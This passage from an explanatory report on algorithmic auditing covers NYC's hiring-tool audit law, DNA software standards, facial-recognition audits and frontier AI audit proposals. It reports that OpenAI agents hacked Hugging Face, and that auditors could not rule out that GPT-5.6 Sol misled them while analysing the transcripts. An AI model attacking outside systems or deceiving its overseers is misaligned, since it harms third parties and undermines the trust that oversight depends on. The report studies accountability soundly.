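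Accounts of the review's dates differ slightly. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the review to 7–13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts came from the later dates. Goyal and colleagues call this review the only external investigation, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. Those advisers were working for OpenAI, so whether they count as external depends on the definition.

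The investigators couldn't use the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had cut off access to it after the attack. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it kept the investigators from testing whether the model would behave the same way again. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation requires, among other things, running every model involved and searching the training data for similar incidents, neither of which was part of this one.

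METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models because three people could not read so many long transcripts. The three delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI allowed the investigators to print only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Evaluators who take no money from a company can still depend on it for future access. In a footnote, the investigators admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

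### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit of a leading AI company should state how much confidence it can support. Their four levels combine access with time:

| Level | Time | Access | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, and some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Differences between documents and practice |
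| 2: moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, and interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections as well | Several million dollars a year | Unknown ways to evade the checks |

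At the lowest level, auditors mostly rely on the company's own statements about what they can't see. At the second level, they repeat some of the company's tests and check whether staff follow the written rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they judged that the two highest levels were not yet feasible. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain.

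One argument for auditing the whole company is that an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might correctly conclude that a public chatbot is well controlled while the company's staff use a more powerful version with fewer restrictions. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so an audit of its public products could have missed it.

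The proposal has not shown that audits at these levels prevent harm. Several of its contributors also work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from more demand for them. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far companies are from meeting the proposal. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which sets out its own levels of access, had to estimate current practice from public information and acknowledges that companies may provide more or less access than it estimates.

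The OpenAI investigation doesn't fit neatly into any of the four levels. It was shorter than a typical first-level audit, but the investigators saw unusually detailed records of one incident. A reader who knew only the level, or only the number of days, would misjudge what the investigators could have found. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each report to list what the auditors did not examine and why, including whether the company denied them access. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can when a client withholds its records.

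## Whether findings lead to change

An audit finding doesn't oblige anyone to act. Amsterdam shelved its welfare model after a disappointing pilot, and the developer of the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied worked with them on a fix. But both organisations had helped to test their own systems. When an organisation doesn't want to know about problems, the pressure to change usually comes from publicity or the law.

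### Naming the companies

Gender Shades, the 2018 audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, published error rates for products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the same portraits. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and Raji and Buolamwini found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered:

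| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

In 2018, the two companies the audit had not named did about as badly as the named ones had the year before. This would be expected if being named led companies to improve, but without 2017 figures for the unnamed companies, the comparison is not conclusive. If Amazon's error rate was also 31% in 2017, naming could explain all of IBM's improvement. If it was 49%, Amazon improved as much as IBM did without being named.

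The named companies had also received their results before publication, so the study can't separate the effect of their learning about the errors from that of the public finding out. The second test used the same portraits, so it can't show how much the software improved on other kinds of photograph. Still, the audit probably hastened the repairs, because three companies are unlikely to have fixed the same fault within months by coincidence.

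Publicity has done less to make companies disclose information. In 2023, soon after the social media platform X first released code for its recommender, a widely read blog post pointed out that key parameters and model weights were missing. Bekavac and Mayer found similar gaps in the 2025 release. Correcting an error gives a company a better product to sell, but X had little to gain from publishing details that competitors and spammers could use.

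Public bodies respond to the press too. San José, California, tested street cameras with object-detection software, and community organisations helped assess the trial. A newspaper story influenced the city more than the assessment did, possibly because a story reaches voters, while an assessment mainly reaches the officials already running the project. But reporters can cover only a few systems and tend to choose ones that make a good story, while a law can also cover systems that no journalist has heard of.

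### What New York City's law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or choose people for promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, and they must publish a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates they use the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

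The law sets no minimum impact ratio, and an employer whose audit shows a large disparity can keep using the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) explains that the law relies on informed choice by job seekers, who can avoid employers with unfair tools and so give employers and software companies a reason to make the tools fairer. But someone who needs a job may not feel free to turn down an employer because of its audit results. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, such as for a disability.

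Employers also have a lot of control over whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring software. One counts the score as half of its decision and the interview as a third, so it needs an audit. The other reverses those weights, so it doesn't need one, and applicants can't check whether either employer uses the weights it claims.

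The duties fall on employers, although most of them lease their tools from other companies. As a city, New York can regulate employers within its borders but not software developers based elsewhere. An employer's auditor may have to test a model without seeing its code or training data, because the employer doesn't have them either.

### Employers that posted nothing

Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for audits and notices, as a job seeker might. The students found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

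The 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. They may not use such a tool, may have decided that theirs falls outside the rules, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have put the audit somewhere hard to find. They may also have completed an audit and kept the results private. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest are violating the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Outsiders face a similar problem with Canada's questionnaire.

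Some employers may have decided that not publishing their results was cheaper. One violation a day at the maximum fine comes to $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and publishing a poor result gives potential opponents evidence for one. Consumer Reports' *New Research* says the researchers suspect that lawyers may therefore advise companies that not complying is less risky.

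This incentive would make the tools look better in published results than they are. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Suppose 100 employers have audits, and half of the audits contain a ratio below the threshold. If 10% of employers with good results publish them but only 2% of those with bad results do, the public sees five good audits and one bad one. A reader would conclude that 83% of the tools pass, when the true figure is 50%.

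The law may also have discouraged employers from using AI hiring tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using them, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. Whether applicants gained depends on what replaced the software, because human recruiters discriminate too.

### What the published audits contain

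For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116 audits from 44 reports. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, though not all of that software falls under the law.

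Most ratios were above 0.8, but 53% of the audits had at least one below it. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, and the disadvantaged group often varied from audit to audit. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had a rate below 80% of the rate for White applicants.

Missing demographic data makes even the good results hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 in the extreme case where all the unknown applicants belonged to the group being measured. Under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28% of the ratios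 fell below 0.8.

Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports relied on it. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 no matter how biased the real tool is.

Other reports were hard to connect to the employer that posted them. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the software company HireVue that seemed to include identical results. This may be legitimate, because the law allows auditors to pool employers' data, but a JetBlue applicant can't tell how much of the audit concerns JetBlue. Gerchick and colleagues also found simple errors. In 54% of the audits, an impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition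 because the ratio compares each group with the most selected one.

Companies still presented the audits as reassurance. One software company wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version of the audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor graded tools as passing various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

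Older audits are also disappearing. Some employers replaced the 2023 audit with the 2024 one at the same web address, and the city keeps no public collection. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. As a result, outsiders often can't compare audits to see whether a tool has become fairer.

### An audit of the regulator

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

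The department mostly waited for complaints, and few arrived. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts these bias audits and could gain business from stricter enforcement.

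The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations involving the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and how companies had posted the results. The department had a formal procedure for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but it had made little use of either.

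All 32 companies came from Cornell University and ACLU lists of employers that had posted an audit. The 17 possible violations therefore involve only employers that had at least tried to comply, and they can't be used to judge employers that had posted no audit. The violations are also unproven, and a single company may account for several.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance if most callers can't get through. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints, closer reviews of audits and more use of technical experts. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without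 them, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had identified.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to start investigations itself. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the department does have this power but rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, much of the problem comes from how the city chose to enforce the law, and the city could correct that without new legislation.

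Enforcement may become stricter under new leadership. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the first ten months of a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities, and WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. More staff would weaken the department's earlier argument that it had the resources only to wait for complaints. But the department still could not make an employer fix a biased tool under Local Law 144, because the law doesn't require that.

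### DNA software that passes its audit

Stricter enforcement would help only if audits that meet the rules are worth having. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined whether they are for software that US forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA from crime scenes. The software uses a sample from the scene and a suspect's DNA profile to calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspect's DNA is in the sample divided by the probability if it isn't. The makers of one leading program, STRmix, say that laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 cases.

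Each laboratory must test the software before using it in casework, which amounts to an internal audit. The test should show which kinds of sample the software can handle, and courts take the findings into account. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. In another, the court counted compliance with recognised standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

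One of those standards, ASB 018, dates from 2020. Jin and colleagues compared it with five laboratory test reports on STRmix, two of them from the same New York City laboratory, and concluded that all five could count as compliant. They then worked out what the standard's tests were meant to achieve and found that the reports fell short at every stage.

The most consequential gap concerns the analyst's estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample. The analyst makes this estimate before running the software, and a wrong one can change the result. In one of New York's tests, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people. When two other laboratories measured the software's accuracy, they gave it the true number, which nobody knows in a real case.

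The standard allows this because accuracy and user input are separate requirements. A laboratory can meet the first by measuring accuracy with the true number of people, and the second by entering wrong numbers and noting whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls. It never has to measure how often an analyst's wrong estimate of that number leads to a wrong answer, which a defendant would want to know.

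The standard also requires laboratories to perform "sufficient" studies but doesn't define the word. For samples from five people, New York's laboratory tested 40 and Maryland's tested 17. Even if a laboratory saw no failures in 17 independent samples, the true failure rate could be as high as 16% (at 95% confidence). With 40 samples, the limit would be about 7%.

None of the laboratories stated beforehand what error rate would be unacceptable. In Maryland's tests, the highest false positive rate was 1.3% and the highest false negative rate was 16%, and the laboratory's report concluded that the software had performed "as expected". At that false positive rate, the software would wrongly link about 13 of every 1,000 people whose DNA was not in the sample. An earlier New York report stated that its false positives were "not a failure of STRmix". No laboratory used its errors to rule out any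 type of sample, so a judge would find no such limit in the reports.

Jin and colleagues interpreted the standard as permissively as they could, and an official inspector might be stricter. Three of the five reports predate the standard, and only Maryland claims to have followed it. The reports come from a public collection that may not be typical of the about 90 US laboratories that use STRmix. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses about such software. None of this affects the main finding, which is about what the standard's wording permits.

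A more specific standard could be hard for laboratories with different equipment and cases to meet. Jin and colleagues answer that the standard could require each laboratory to set its own limits rather than impose one error rate on everyone. Each laboratory would state in advance which samples it intends to analyse and what performance it would accept, then stop using the software on samples that fail. Outsiders could then hold the laboratory to those limits. They could also object if the limits were too generous, which is why Jin and colleagues want defence lawyers to help write the standard.

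### Why require assessments that firms can bend

Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, expected firms to interpret a duty to assess impacts in ways that suit their existing aims, such as making a profit and avoiding liability. Firms have room to do this because an assessment depends on knowledge that only the system's developers have, so a regulator has to leave them some discretion and rely on their cooperation. The assessment can then lose much of its value even if no one lies. For example, a legal department might treat it as a way to show that the firm was careful, and discourage staff from writing down a harm that a court could later hold against the firm.

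Selbst still favours requiring assessments, because they have two purposes. The first is to make firms consider harm early and prevent it, which he thinks firms' incentives will make difficult at first. The second is to produce records that the public and lawmakers can use to learn how firms build and test these systems. These records can help even if many firms comply half-heartedly, because a regulator that knows little about an industry can learn from imperfect documents and write better rules later.

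New York's experience offers some support for this, although its law requires audits and not impact assessments. The audits did little to inform job seekers, but Gerchick and colleagues used them to identify specific faults in the law and propose remedies, such as collecting the audits in one place and standardizing their format. The lists of employers also gave the Comptroller a set of companies to check. But this kind of learning requires someone willing to change the rules and documents that people can find, and an employer that overwrites last year's audit removes part of that evidence.

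The learning period also does harm if the public mistakes a weak audit for a strong one. A judge who trusts a compliant DNA test may admit evidence that they would have examined more closely without the test.

Courts can push public bodies to test their algorithms even without a dedicated audit law. In the *Bridges* case in 2020, the Court of Appeal in England and Wales found that a police force had not done enough to check whether its live facial recognition software was biased. Police use of the technology has since come with audit documents. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that these documents, like those for the algorithm that set exam grades in England during the pandemic, followed no set standard and resembled ordinary government quality checks. A public body that has to justify its conduct to a judge can adapt its tests to the system, which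 avoids some of the box-ticking that a fixed standard encourages. However, the results are harder to compare, and a court can act only after somebody brings a case.

### Annual audits for frontier developers

Lawmakers have begun to impose similar duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York State will do so from January 2027.

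New York State's law applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Revenue is much easier to verify than how heavily a manager weighs a score, which determines whether the city's law applies. A missing document from a company of that size would therefore be stronger evidence of noncompliance than a missing hiring audit.

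The fines are still modest. New York State can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company above the revenue threshold. A developer that expects an honest report to delay a product worth far more may be willing to pay the fine. Lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation could matter more, but only if outsiders learn what the auditors found.

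Whether an audit leads to change also depends on the standard the auditors apply. If they check only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, the developer can pass by promising little. Such an audit could still expose a developer that breaks its promises. To judge whether the promises are strict enough, someone other than the developer would have to decide which risks are unacceptable. They would also need the power to stop the developer from using a model that poses those risks.
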